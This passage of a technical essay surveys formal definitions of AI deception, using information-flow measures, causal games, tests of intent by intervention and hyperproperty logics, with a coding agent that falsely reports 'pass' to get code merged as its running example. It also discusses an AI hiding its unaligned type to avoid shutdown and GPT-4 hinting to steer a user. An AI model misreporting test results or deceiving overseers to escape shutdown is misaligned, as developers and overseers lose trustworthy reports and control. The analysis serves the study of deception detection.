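After the first message, the least surprising run that fits has degree 0, and the code passes in it, so she believes that the code passes. After the correction, only the runs with degrees 1 and 2 fit. The code fails in the less surprising of them, so she now believes that it fails, and her beliefs stay consistent throughout. If the code really fails, she held a false belief for an hour and then a true one.

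Friedman and Halpern prove that this definition agrees with Moses and Shoham's when the assumption picks out exactly the most plausible runs among those a person considers possible. The ranking also gives an answer when all of those runs turn out to be wrong.

They illustrate the change of mind with someone who tests a faulty circuit and believes that as few components as possible are broken. If a new reading fits any of her current explanations, she keeps only those. If it fits none, she replaces them all with the explanations that fit the readings with the fewest faults.

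The ranking affects what she believes even when the readings stay the same. In their example, one set of readings has three explanations: gate A is broken, gates B and C are both broken, or gates B and D are both broken. If she prefers explanations with fewer faults, she believes that gate A is broken. If she prefers one explanation to another only when its faults are a subset of the other's, she can't choose among the three. An auditor who wants to know whether a report misled the developer therefore also has to find out how the developer ranks runs.

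The developer may also be unsure which ranking to use. Friedman and Halpern imagine an island where one tribe usually tells the truth and the other usually lies, and a visitor, Alice, doesn't know which tribe Bob belongs to. What he says is probably true if he is from the first tribe and probably false if he is from the second. In their account, Alice believes a statement only if it is more plausible than its negation under every ranking she considers possible, so she doesn't believe something just because Bob says it. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know whether she has the truthful agent or the reversed-code agent doesn't believe a false "pass", so it doesn't deceive her.

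If we say the hearer believes whatever is more than 50% likely, she can believe each of two claims without believing both together, as Friedman and Halpern point out. Suppose two independent components each have a 60% chance of passing. She would believe that the first passes and that the second passes, but not that both do, because the chance of that is only 36%. Probabilities are more useful for measuring how much a message influences her.

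### Measuring a false belief in bits

Researchers in computer security have measured how much an attacker learns about a secret. They used to define a leak as a reduction in the attacker's uncertainty. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider show in *Belief in Information Flow* that this definition fails when the attacker starts with a wrong belief.

In their example, the password is A, B or C. The attacker is 98% sure that it is A and gives B and C 1% each, but it is really C. He tries A and the program rejects it. He now gives B and C 50% each, so his uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit. By the older measure, nothing has leaked. But he has plainly learned something, because the probability he gives to the right password has risen from 1% to 50%.

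Clarkson and colleagues therefore measure how far the attacker's belief is from the truth before and after he sees the output. For a single true state, the distance is −log₂ of the probability that he gives to that state. The flow of information is the first distance minus the second:

Q = log₂(probability of the truth afterwards / probability of the truth before)

For the password, Q is log₂(0.50 / 0.01), or about 5.64 bits.

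Q is negative if the attacker ends up further from the truth, which Clarkson and colleagues call misinformation. One of their programs outputs a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and flips it otherwise. If the attacker starts at 50% for each value and the program flips the bit, the probability he assigns to the true value falls to 1%, and Q is about −5.64 bits. He has also become much more certain, so by the older measure this would be a leak of 0.92 bits. A faulty password checker that reverses its answer 10% of the time can move an attacker a little more than 3 bits from the truth.

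The same formula works for a report to a developer. Suppose the code fails, and before reading the report she gives failure a probability of 0.1. She thinks the agent is 95% reliable, whether the code passes or fails. The agent writes "pass". By Bayes' rule, she should now give failure a probability of

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0058

Q is log₂(0.0058 / 0.1), or about −4.1 bits. If the agent had reported "fail", the probability would have risen to about 0.68, and Q would have been about +2.8 bits.

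Clarkson and colleagues prove that these amounts add up over a series of observations. If the developer later reruns the tests and becomes certain that the code fails, the rerun moves her about 7.4 bits towards the truth. The total for the false report and the rerun is about 3.3 bits, the same as if she had run the tests at the start. The false report therefore doesn't change how much she learns in the end, but she may merge the code while she is further from the truth.

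Q has no finite value when a developer becomes certain of something false, because she then gives the truth a probability of 0 and her distance from it is infinite. Clarkson and colleagues avoid this by allowing restrictions on beliefs, such as a minimum probability for every possible secret. The definition of belief by expected traces covers false certainty, and Q covers the more common case where a reader is misled but still has some doubt.

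Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005) also assume that the attacker knows the program's source code, so he can be wrong about the secret but not about how the program works. They show that a deterministic program can never produce misinformation for such an attacker. The true secret makes the observed output certain, while other secrets may not produce it, so seeing the output can only raise the probability of the true secret or leave it unchanged.

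The always-pass agent is deterministic, but if a developer wrongly thinks it is 95% reliable, it moves her belief 4.1 bits away from the truth whenever the code fails. Her mistake about the agent causes the misinformation. Similarly, under the expected-traces definition, she can form a false belief only if a run occurs that she didn't expect.

An agent that really is 95% reliable also moves her 4.1 bits from the truth when it mistakenly passes failing code. The two agents differ only on average. If 10% of the code fails, the reliable agent's reports move her about 0.30 bits towards the truth on average, and the always-pass agent's move her about 0.28 bits away from it. Calculating these averages requires the whole distribution of runs. Even then, Q would be the same for an agent that wrote "pass" by mistake and one that wrote it to get its work accepted.

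## The view that deception needs intent, tested by intervention

Most of the philosophers in Heidenreich's review would say that deception needs intent, so an agent that writes a false "pass" deceives the developer if it does so to get its work accepted, but not if it does so by mistake. People who hold this view have to explain how to find out what an agent intends, since ordinary logs don't record it. One proposal is to test for intent by intervention, which means setting one variable by hand and asking how the agent would then have behaved. If an agent misleads the developer only to get its code merged, it has no reason to mislead her once the merge is certain.

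### A bluff in a war game

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this idea to a two-player war game. The speaker is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the speaker knows its strength. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the hearer sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The choice works as a message about the speaker's strength, just as a report is a message about the code.

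The hearer earns 1 for attacking a weak speaker or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The speaker earns 2 if the hearer doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Sahbane and colleagues model this as a structural causal game, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, together with probabilities and payoffs. Each player chooses a policy, a rule for how to act on each thing it might observe.

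Suppose the hearer attacks only after a retreat. It then never attacks a speaker that always defends, so that speaker earns 2 every time, plus 1 in the 90% of cases where it is strong. An honest speaker, which defends when strong and retreats when weak, also earns 3 when strong but only 1 when weak, because its retreat brings on an attack.

| Speaker's policy | Hearer attacks only after a retreat | Hearer never attacks |
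|---|---|---|
| always defend | 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 | 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 |
| honest | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 2 + 1 = 3.0 |

Bluffing scores slightly higher than honesty against a hearer who attacks after retreats. A speaker that always defends is strong nine times in ten, so the hearer is usually right to hold back and has no reason to change her policy either. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing policy alone.

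The right-hand column shows the test for intent. If the hearer would never attack, whatever the speaker did, the honest policy would earn 3.0 and the bluff 2.9, so the speaker would switch to honesty. The speaker therefore bluffed to prevent the attack, and in this sense it intended the hearer's response.

Sahbane and colleagues also test beliefs by behaviour. A player believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false. When a weak speaker defends, the hearer holds back, as she would if she had seen that the speaker was strong, but she would have attacked if she had seen that it was weak. She therefore falsely believes that the speaker is strong. In the running example, a developer believes that the code passes if she merges it but would have sent it back after seeing it fail. By this test,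 a developer who merges everything has no belief about the code, whatever she thinks.

Under their definition, a speaker deceives a hearer about a statement if the speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision, the hearer falsely believes the statement, and the speaker does not believe it. The weak bluffer meets all three conditions.

However, the bluffer defends whether it is strong or weak, so the belief test oddly implies that it has no belief about its own strength, which it has just observed. The bluffer still counts as deceptive because the definition, like Carson's, requires only that the speaker not believe the statement. It would not count as deceptive under the traditional definition, which requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false.

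### The same run with a different payoff

If we change one payoff so that a weak speaker also prefers to defend, always defending earns 3.0 against either hearer. Retreating when weak earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 if the hearer attacks after a retreat, and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 if she never attacks. The speaker therefore still defends even when the hearer never attacks, so by the test it did not intend to prevent an attack.

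The weak speaker still defends, and the hearer still holds back because she falsely believes the speaker is strong. The trace (weak, defend, no attack) occurs in both games, but it is deception only in the original one. The hearer's losses are also the same, since she is wrong one time in ten in both games. An auditor can't tell from the log which game produced it unless the log includes the payoffs.

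A critic might reply that the speaker in the changed game could be defending partly to avoid an attack and partly because it likes to. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same test but develops a fuller theory of intent that allows for mixed reasons. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

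In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice donates to charity to help people, look good to her friends and save tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. They therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good if the alternative also produced them.

In the changed war game, retreating would be just as good if both "no attack" and the pleasure of defending were guaranteed, but not if only one of them were. If the modeller lists that pleasure as a separate outcome, the speaker partly intended to prevent the attack after all. The verdict on intent can therefore depend on which outcomes the modeller lists.

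We can answer the critic by changing the payoffs once more, so that the speaker also earns nothing for avoiding an attack. It then defends only because it likes defending, so even under the fuller theory it has no intention to influence the hearer, and the trace is still the same.

### A checker that tries every setting

Sahbane and colleagues turn their definitions into an algorithm. For each setting of the chance variables, such as "the speaker is weak", the algorithm works out whether the speaker intends the hearer's decision, what both players believe, and whether the statement is true. It reports deception if all the conditions hold in at least one setting. Because it checks every setting, it finds every policy that is deceptive under the definitions and flags no others.

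They then use this checker to train a speaker with a method called shielding. Shielding starts from a reference policy known to be safe and adopts a higher-reward policy only if the checker finds no deception in it. They compare it with path-specific objectives, a method that trains the speaker in a version of the game where its act cannot affect the hearer. In the war game, both methods produced the honest policy, while a speaker trained with neither learned to bluff.

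In their other experiment, the speaker sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and names a number to the hearer, who then bets on which number the speaker saw. The speaker normally gains when the hearer bets correctly, but in 10% of cases it gains more if she bets on the next number up (or on 0, if the speaker saw 2). Ordinary training again produced a deceptive speaker, and shielding produced an honest one. With path-specific objectives the speaker learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the hearer. Training a coding agent with path-specific objectives could be just as unhelpful, since a test report is meant to influence what the developer does.

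Sahbane and colleagues describe both games as simplistic. Each has one time step and a fixed hearer policy, and the best policies can be worked out by hand. Trying every setting would also be infeasible in realistic problems. They suggest sampling the settings instead, but a sample can miss the one setting where the agent deceives. For a coding agent, the settings would include every codebase and every possible test log.

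The verdict also depends on which policy the checker compares the bluff with. A speaker that always retreats would earn 2.1 if the hearer never attacked (2 for peace, plus 1 in the 10% of cases where it is weak). That is less than the 2.9 from always defending, so the bluffer would not switch even if peace were certain. A checker that compared the bluff only with "always retreat" would therefore find no intent. It has to consider the honest policy as well, so somebody must already know what honest behaviour would be.

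### Two systems with the same runs

The closure argument showed that no rule on single traces captures non-deception, but it left open whether a hyperproperty could. If deception needs intent, hyperproperties of the system's actual runs cannot capture non-deception either.

Take the forgotten template and the stakes-driven agent, and suppose that their owners use both only where approval is at stake. Each system then has exactly two traces:

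- (approval, code passes, all passed, "pass")
- (approval, code fails, one failed, "pass")

The template and the stakes-driven agent have the same set of traces, so any hyperproperty that allows one also allows the other. If the agent deceives and the template does not, then no hyperproperty can forbid only the agent.

The proof applies to every HyperLTL formula, regardless of how many quantifiers it has. It also applies to statements about what the developer knows, because the knowledge operator depends only on the system's runs. It applies to statements about what she believes if she expects the same runs from both systems. Adding probabilities makes no difference if the code fails equally often in both.

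Including internal computation in the trace might distinguish a script from a planning agent, but it would not always distinguish two planning agents that have the same policy for different reasons. With planning speakers in the original and changed war games, both speakers always defend, so both systems have the traces (strong, defend, no attack) and (weak, defend, no attack). If training has reduced each speaker's policy to the same lookup table, even full records of their computation are identical. Only the payoffs that led to the policy differ. On this account, intent depends on why an agent has its policy, and an agent can carry out the policy without producing any record of the reason.

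### Runs under intervention

The obvious remedy is to add runs that the deployed systems never produce. If an auditor sets s to *nothing* and gives both systems failing code, only the stakes-driven agent changes its report, so requiring indifference to stakes distinguishes the two systems. The requirement can then be stated as a hyperproperty again, but of a larger system that includes the auditor's experiments.

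Changing the stakes differs slightly from the test in the war game, which fixes the hearer's response. In a coding session, the response r comes after the agent's message m, so replaying the session with r set to "merge" can't change m. The speaker in the war game behaves differently because it chooses a new policy for a world where no attack will come.

Ward and colleagues define intent with a *policy oracle*, a function that gives the policy an agent would adopt under each intervention. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if fixing that outcome would lead it to adopt a different policy. An auditor can apply this definition without knowing the agent's payoffs. They prove that it agrees with the definition based on payoffs if the agent adopts the best policy under every intervention and departs from its baseline policy only for a strictly higher payoff.

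The condition about strictly higher payoffs matters for the stakes-driven agent. Suppose the agent earns 1 if the developer merges the code and cares about nothing else. If the merge is certain, the truth and a false "pass" both earn 1. Under the payoff definition, the agent intended the merge, because the truth would now be just as good. But the agent has no reason to change what it writes, so a behavioural test may miss the intent. The war game avoids this problem because a weak speaker earns 1 for retreating, which makes honesty strictly better once an attack is impossible.

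With a language model, the auditor usually intervenes by changing the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. GPT-4 stopped hinting when they changed the user's message to include "banana", but went on hinting when the message included "apple" instead. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

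Another of their tests is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised the subject only when the user named it, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised the subject from the start, and the new wording may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. Under both explanations, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. Telling a coding agent "I will merge this whatever you report" could likewise change what it thinks the developer wants.

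### Logics for what would have happened

Logicians have added counterfactuals to temporal logic, usually following the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds if, among the situations where A is true, B is true in those most similar to the actual situation. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) applies this to systems with several agents. The similar situations are other traces of the same system, and the counterfactual is true by default if A is true in none of the traces considered.

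This definition can't identify the stakes-driven agent. None of the agent's traces has s = *nothing*, so "if nothing had been at stake, it would have reported the failure" and "if nothing had been at stake, it would have reported a pass" are both true by default. Both are also true of the template. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023), which extends Lewis's theory to infinite traces, leaves open whether counterfactuals about whole systems should compare different models of the system. The test for intent needs such a comparison, because a hearer who never attacks is not part of the original game.

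Another approach is to quantify over policies, which logicians call strategies. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (2021) introduces HyperATL*, whose quantifier ⟨⟨A⟩⟩π means that the agents in group A have a strategy such that every resulting run, named π, satisfies the rest of the formula. The logic includes HyperLTL as a special case. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) adds a way to require several agents to follow the same strategy.

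*Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) gives every strategy its own variable, so a formula can specify which player uses which strategy in which run. The logic can express, for example, that no player could reach its goal sooner by being the only one to change strategy.

The test for intent fits this notation well. Let x be the speaker's actual strategy and t the hearer's, and start the game with a weak speaker. The speaker intends to prevent the attack if

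∃y ∃n. (**G** ¬attack_π₂ ∧ π₂ ≽ π₁ ∧ π₁ ≻ π₃) [π₁: (x, t), π₂: (y, n), π₃: (y, t)]

Here ≽ means "earns the speaker at least as much as" and ≻ means "earns the speaker more than". The run π₁ is what actually happens. In π₂, the speaker uses some alternative y against a hearer who never attacks, and in π₃ it uses y against the actual hearer. The formula is true if some y earns the speaker less than π₁ against the actual hearer, but at least as much as π₁ against the hearer who never attacks. With y as "retreat if weak", the three runs earn the speaker 2, 3 and 1, so the formula is true. If the weak speaker prefers to defend, the same runs earn 3, 2 and 0, and no other alternative meets the condition, so the formula is false.

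The formula compares single runs, not averages over strong and weak speakers, so an auditor has to test each type separately. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that no algorithm can decide every formula of their logic on every game. They give an algorithm for a large fragment in which each strategy helps to build only one run, but the formula above is outside that fragment because y appears in two runs. In a game as small as this one, an auditor can try every strategy instead.

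Checking the formula still requires knowing the payoffs, because it compares the speaker's payoff across runs. Strategic logics let us state exactly what intent requires, but evidence about the payoffs has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's training reward or an experiment.

### Intention as a primitive operator

Many logics of deception don't define intention at all. They include an operator I for "intends" alongside operators for belief and communication, and specify how these relate. One definition of lying in Heidenreich's review, by Sakama and colleagues, is

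C*ₐₕ*p ∧ B*ₐ*¬p ∧ I*ₐ*B*ₕ*p

so the agent *a* tells the hearer *h* that p, believes that p is false, and intends the hearer to believe it. Among the definitions of lying that use such operators, only this one meets all of Heidenreich's philosophical criteria. None of the definitions of deception does.

These logics can distinguish the stakes-driven agent from the template even though the two systems have the same traces. A model in these logics specifies what each agent intends as well as the runs, so it can give the two systems different intentions.

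A primitive operator can also distinguish intentions that lead to the same outcome. In O'Neill's definition, which Heidenreich also discusses, the liar intends the hearer to believe that the liar believes p (I*ₐ*B*ₕ*B*ₐ*p). A coding agent might care more about seeming sincere than about what the developer thinks of the code. If the developer merges the code either way, holding the merge fixed can't show which of these beliefs the agent wanted her to have.

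However, the operator provides no way to determine what a real agent intends. Heidenreich notes that agent designers do not usually work with these operators, and that applying the definitions to actual agents needs more research. For a similar reason, Ward and colleagues object to frameworks that treat intention as primitive. They add that such frameworks are hard to combine with statistical learning, which makes the frameworks unsuitable for judging the intentions of machine-learning systems.

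Primitive operators are more useful when an agent's program stores its beliefs and goals explicitly. In another design by Sakama that Heidenreich describes, the agent has a store of knowledge and a separate store of possible disinformation. If its knowledge doesn't support its intended claim, the agent can ignore some facts and add disinformation. Suppose the knowledge store contains "one test failed" and the agent's goal is to argue that all tests passed. The agent has to leave out the failure and add a false pass, and an engineer can see both changes in its memory.

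Even here, the intention is not stored as a separate entry. Heidenreich treats it as implicit in the design, because the agent changes its knowledge only when the original knowledge would not let it make the claim. An engineer who infers intent from these changes therefore also relies on a counterfactual. She also can't look up a language model's beliefs and goals in such a store.

### Definitions that leave intent out

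Some researchers prefer to define deception by its effect on the hearer. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, leave beliefs and intentions out of their definition because people disagree about whether artificial agents have them. They also want a broad definition because a guarantee against every kind of deception would be valuable in safety-critical systems.

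They define an *incentive to deceive* by comparing two versions of a game. In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and only the AI knows which. The AI decides whether to help people, and a human decides whether to shut it down. The AI gains or loses 10 depending on whether the human leaves it running, but only 1 depending on whether it acts as its type prefers. At the equilibrium they study, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. In the comparison game, the human can see whether the AI is aligned, so she shuts down every unaligned AI, and nothing the AI does can change her decision. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive her, because it influences her decision only when she can't see its type, and she then acts differently than she would if she could see it.

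This definition also covers deception that is a side effect. In another of their games, an AI earns a reward only for precise predictions of whether a diamond is in a vault. It gives coordinates that the human operator can't understand, so she can only guess. The AI gains nothing from her confusion, but under the definition it still has an incentive to deceive her.

The definition gives the same result for both sets of payoffs in the war game, whether the speaker defends for safety or for pleasure. In both versions, a weak speaker could reveal its type by retreating, and a hearer who saw its type would attack. This makes the definition useful for protecting hearers, who are equally misled in both games, but less useful for judging whether the speaker is to blame.

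Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that the breadth of their definition is both a strength and a weakness, and suggest that future work separate intentional from unintentional deception. But they warn against requiring only that an agent report its beliefs accurately, because the agent could meet that requirement by manipulating its own beliefs. For example, a coding agent could avoid reading the test log whenever it expects failures.

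*AI Deception* defines deception functionally, with three conditions. The hearer's action must bring the speaker an actual or potential benefit, the action must be rational given what the hearer believes, and this belief must differ from the speaker's own. The survey leaves out intent because it is unclear whether a model's written reasoning reveals its genuine intentions. However, the third condition still requires an auditor to determine what the speaker believes.

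The survey's definition also differs from Sahbane and colleagues' when a lie happens to be true. Suppose an agent reads an outdated log that shows a failure and reports "pass" to get its work accepted, but the code does pass. Under Sahbane and colleagues' definition, the developer is not deceived, because her belief is true. Under the survey's definition she is, because her belief differs from the agent's and her response benefits the agent.

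The survey adds three signs of strategic behaviour to separate deception from hallucination. A deceptive signal becomes more likely as the speaker gains more from it, it recurs in similar contexts, and controlled interventions show that it affects what the hearer believes and does. If approval is always at stake, nobody can observe whether the stakes-driven agent's false reports become more common as it gains more from them. An auditor who applies the survey's criteria therefore has to vary the stakes, just as she would to test for intent.

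## Whether HyperLTL and epistemic temporal logic can express each other

The comparison view and the knowledge view often produce the same rule in different notation. Indifference to stakes, for example, has a version in terms of knowledge. Imagine an observer *e* who sees the agent's evidence and nothing else. If the messages depend only on the evidence, this observer can always predict the next one:

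**G**(K*ₑ***X** m ∨ K*ₑ***X** ¬m)

If all runs start in the same state, this is equivalent to the HyperLTL version of indifference that uses **R**. (Where m has more than two values, the rule applies to each proposition that encodes one.)

In their 2014 paper on HyperLTL, Clarkson and colleagues state a theorem that every formula of epistemic temporal logic has a HyperLTL counterpart that is true of exactly the same systems. Bozzelli and colleagues, however, prove that some epistemic formulas have no such counterpart, and that some HyperLTL formulas have no epistemic one. Both results can hold because the two groups use different definitions of the runs that a quantifier ranges over.

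### One moment on every run

The epistemic formula that HyperLTL cannot express is about a hearer who sees nothing at all:

∀ **X F** K*ₕ*¬p

**F** means "sooner or later", and **X** skips the first step, which is the same on every run. The hearer remembers everything and counts the steps, but she has no observations, so she can't tell the runs apart. She therefore knows that p is false at a given step only if p is false at that step on every run. The formula requires a single step at which p is false on all runs.

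The HyperLTL formula ∀π. **X F** ¬p_π is too weak, because each run may have its own moment. Adding a second quantifier and requiring p to be false on both runs at once is still too weak. Suppose a system has three runs that take turns:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | p | – | – | p | – | – |
| Run B | – | p | – | – | p | – |
| Run C | – | – | p | – | – | p |

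For any two of these runs, p is false on both at any step where it is true on the third. But at every step p is true on some run, so the hearer never knows that p is false. A formula that compares three runs in this way fails on four runs that take turns, and in general one that compares n runs fails on n + 1.

This example rules out only the most obvious translations. To rule out every translation, Bozzelli and colleagues build two finite-state systems for each number n. In the first, at every step after the start, p is true on some run and false on another. The second is the same except that they erase a single p, so at one step p is false on every run. The epistemic formula is therefore false of the first system and true of the second.

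No HyperLTL formula of size less than n can distinguish the two systems, because it is too short to name all the runs at once. On the runs it names, the blank step looks the same as a nearby step where only an unnamed run has p. Bozzelli and colleagues arrange the p's in a nested, fractal pattern so that enough such steps are always nearby.

### Borrowing a run to carry a mark

HyperLTL could express the formula if it had a way to mark the right moment. Let u be a flag, and let μ be a run that carries it:

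∃μ ∀π. **X**(**F** u_μ ∧ **G**(u_μ → ¬p_π))

This requires a run μ on which the flag u is true at some step after the first, and requires p to be false on every run at each step where u is true on μ. Under the ordinary semantics, u is a proposition of the system, and the system may have no run on which u is true at the right step.

Clarkson and colleagues also define a wider set of traces that lets a formula use propositions the system doesn't contain. This set includes a copy of each run for every possible pattern of the new propositions, so μ can be a copy of any run with the flag raised at the right step. The formula above now means the same as the epistemic one, because a quantifier over runs can serve as a quantifier over propositions.

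For each knowledge operator, their general translation uses one run to mark the steps at which the hearer has the knowledge, and another to mark how far back the histories must agree. The wider set of traces doesn't appear in the theorem's statement, but the proof relies on propositions from outside the system. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) had already included the wider set in the definition of an earlier logic, and claimed that this logic subsumed epistemic temporal logic for observers who can count steps.

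Bozzelli and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that the translation works under this wider semantics. Their theorem applies to the narrower semantics, where quantifiers range only over the system's actual runs. This has since become the usual reading, and Finkbeiner, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, treats the two logics as incomparable in his later survey.

In practice, an engineer can choose either semantics. If she adds a component to her model that raises a flag at arbitrary steps and affects nothing else, the ordinary semantics of the enlarged model matches the wider semantics of the original.

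### Two runs followed together

In the other direction, Bozzelli and colleagues use this HyperLTL formula:

∃π ∃π′. p_π **U** (p_π ∧ ¬p_π′ ∧ **X G**(p_π ↔ p_π′))

Suppose p means that a project's status page is green. The formula requires two sessions and a moment such that the page is green in the first session up to and including that moment, red in the second at that moment, and the same in both at every later step. In other words, a failure can show on the page once and then have no further effect on it.

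The knowledge operator can't express this because it compares two runs only by what an observer has seen of them so far. It then evaluates the rest of the formula on the second run alone, so it can't keep comparing the two runs after that point.

The proof again uses pairs of systems. In the first system of each pair, two runs satisfy the formula because, after they differ, p stays false on both for n steps and then becomes true on both. In the second system, p becomes true one step later on one of those runs, so no pair of runs satisfies the formula. An observer who can see p gains nothing from comparing runs, because each run begins with its own pattern of p, so she already knows which run she is in. An observer who can't see p considers every run possible at every step. In both cases, an epistemic formula that is short compared with n can't distinguish the two systems.

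### Logics that contain both

Clarkson and colleagues also introduced HyperCTL*, which allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula, including after temporal operators. This does not solve the problem of the shared moment. In ∀π. **X F** ∀π′. ¬p_π′, the inner quantifier ranges only over runs that have the same history as π up to the step where it is evaluated. It misses the runs that branched off earlier, which the hearer who sees nothing still considers possible. The proof by Bozzelli and colleagues also covers HyperCTL*.

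They therefore add two things to it: a quantifier ∀ᴳ, which ranges over all runs from the start of the system but evaluates them at the current step, and operators for the past. With **G**⁻ for "at every step so far", "the hearer knows that x" becomes

∀ᴳπ′. **G**⁻(m_π ↔ m_π′) → x_π′

Every epistemic formula has a translation of this kind, and a program can produce it in time proportional to the formula's length. The new logic also expresses *distributed knowledge*, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their observations. For example, one developer may have the agent's report and another the deployment log, and they know that the release is broken only when they combine the two. Epistemic logic can't define distributed knowledge in terms of what each member knows separately.

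HyperQPTL takes a different route and makes the borrowed flag official. It adds quantifiers over propositions, each of which marks the same steps on all runs:

∃u ∀π. **X**(**F** u ∧ **G**(u → ¬p_π))

In *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2020) restate Rabe's proof that HyperQPTL can imitate the knowledge operator. Their example is a puzzle about three cryptographers at dinner. Either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid the bill. If one of them paid, the other two must find out that a colleague paid, but not which one. Rules for reports can have the same form. For instance, a rule might require an agent to tell a customer that a reviewer rejected the code without revealing which reviewer.

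| Logic | One moment on all runs | Two runs followed together | Checking a finite-state system |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLTL | no | yes | decidable, with a further exponential for each switch between ∀ and ∃ after the first |
| Epistemic temporal logic | yes | no | decidable, but no fixed number of exponentials bounds the cost |
| HyperCTL* with past | yes | yes | decidable, in h-fold exponential space |
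| HyperQPTL | yes | yes | decidable, by a method similar to HyperLTL's |

Here h roughly counts the switches between ∀ and ∃, with extra counts for some temporal operators between them. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that this bound is exact, but it is stated in terms of the combined size of the formula and the system. The HyperLTL figure is for a fixed formula and a growing system, so the two are not directly comparable.

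### What the hearer learns about a fixed fact

None of these papers discusses deception. The consequences for honest reporting below combine their results with a few extra steps.

If the fact x is fixed at the start of a session, HyperLTL can express the rule against false belief with one ∀ and one ∃, by requiring that for every run there is an expected run with the same messages and the same fact. But that single expected run has to match the whole conversation, whereas the developer at any given step needs only a run that fits the messages so far.

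Suppose she expects the agent to correct any false report of a pass eventually, but the code fails and the agent repeats "pass" forever. She is never certain that the code passes, because a correction could still come at the next step. But no run she expects matches the entire conversation, so this is a breach under the HyperLTL formula. That is arguably the better result, since she waits forever for a correction that the agent never sends.

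The two versions agree if her expected runs are exactly the runs of some finite-state model. In that case, if every beginning of the conversation has an expected partner with the right fact, so does the whole conversation. König's lemma, a theorem about infinite trees with finitely many branches at each point, implies that if such runs fit the conversation for arbitrarily many steps, one of the model's runs fits it forever.

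The rule "the hearer sooner or later learns the truth" has the same shape as the formula that HyperLTL can't express:

∀ **F**(K*ₕ*x ∨ K*ₕ*¬x)

But when x is fixed and the system has finitely many states, HyperLTL can express this rule too, because the rule is then equivalent to informativeness, the HyperLTL rule that runs with the same messages must agree on whether the code passes. Suppose that on some run the developer never learns whether the code passes. Then at every step, there is a run with the same messages so far and the opposite result. By König's lemma, there is also a run with the same messages forever and the opposite result, which violates informativeness. Conversely, if two runs violate informativeness, the developer can never tell which one she is in.

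So for fixed facts, informativeness means that the developer eventually learns the truth. By a similar argument, she learns it by a single deadline that holds for all sessions, though that deadline may be far too late to help her.

### When the fact can change

During a real coding session, the agent keeps editing the code. Let x now mean that the current version passes. A weak requirement would be that at some step after the first, the developer knows whether it does:

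∀ **X F**(K*ₕ*x ∨ K*ₕ*¬x)

Neither HyperLTL nor HyperCTL* can express this rule, as the systems that Bozzelli and colleagues built also show. If x replaces p and the agent stays silent, the developer sees nothing. In the first system of each pair, x is true on some run and false on another at every step after the start, so she never knows whether the current version passes. In the second, there is one step at which x is false on every run, so she knows at that step that the current version fails. The rule is false of the first system and true of the second, but no short HyperLTL formula can separate them. A formula that worked for all agents would also have to work for silent ones, so no such formula exists.

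An engineer can avoid the problem by tying the requirement to an event in the log. For instance, she may require the developer to know whether the current version passes whenever the agent sends a report. HyperLTL can express this even if the code changes:

∀π ∀π′. (report_π → (x_π ↔ x_π′)) **W** (m_π ↮ m_π′)

Whenever a report is made in two runs that have had the same messages so far, the code must be in the same condition in both. Two finite runs are enough to prove a breach. The rule is also more useful than a promise that the developer will know the code's condition at some point, since she usually decides whether to merge when she reads the report.

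### Conventions and common knowledge

The reversed code, in which "pass" means a failure, misleads nobody who knows it. But suppose the agent switches to ordinary words whenever it thinks a developer hasn't heard of the code. To read "pass" correctly, she then has to know both the code and whether the agent knows that she knows it. The agent can't predict how she will read its message unless it knows what she thinks about this. A doubt at any level can reverse the meaning of the message.

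No such doubt remains if the code is *common knowledge*, meaning that both parties know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In terms of runs, a statement is common knowledge if it is true on every run that can be reached from the actual one in any number of steps, where each step goes from one run to another that has looked the same so far to the agent or to the developer.

The chains can be long. Suppose the agent announces the reversed code, the developer acknowledges the message, and the agent acknowledges her acknowledgement, where any of these messages may get lost. Whoever sent the last message to arrive can't tell whether it did, so the actual run looks the same to that sender as a run in which that message was lost. A chain of such steps leads back to the run in which the announcement never arrived, so the code never becomes common knowledge, however many messages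 get through.

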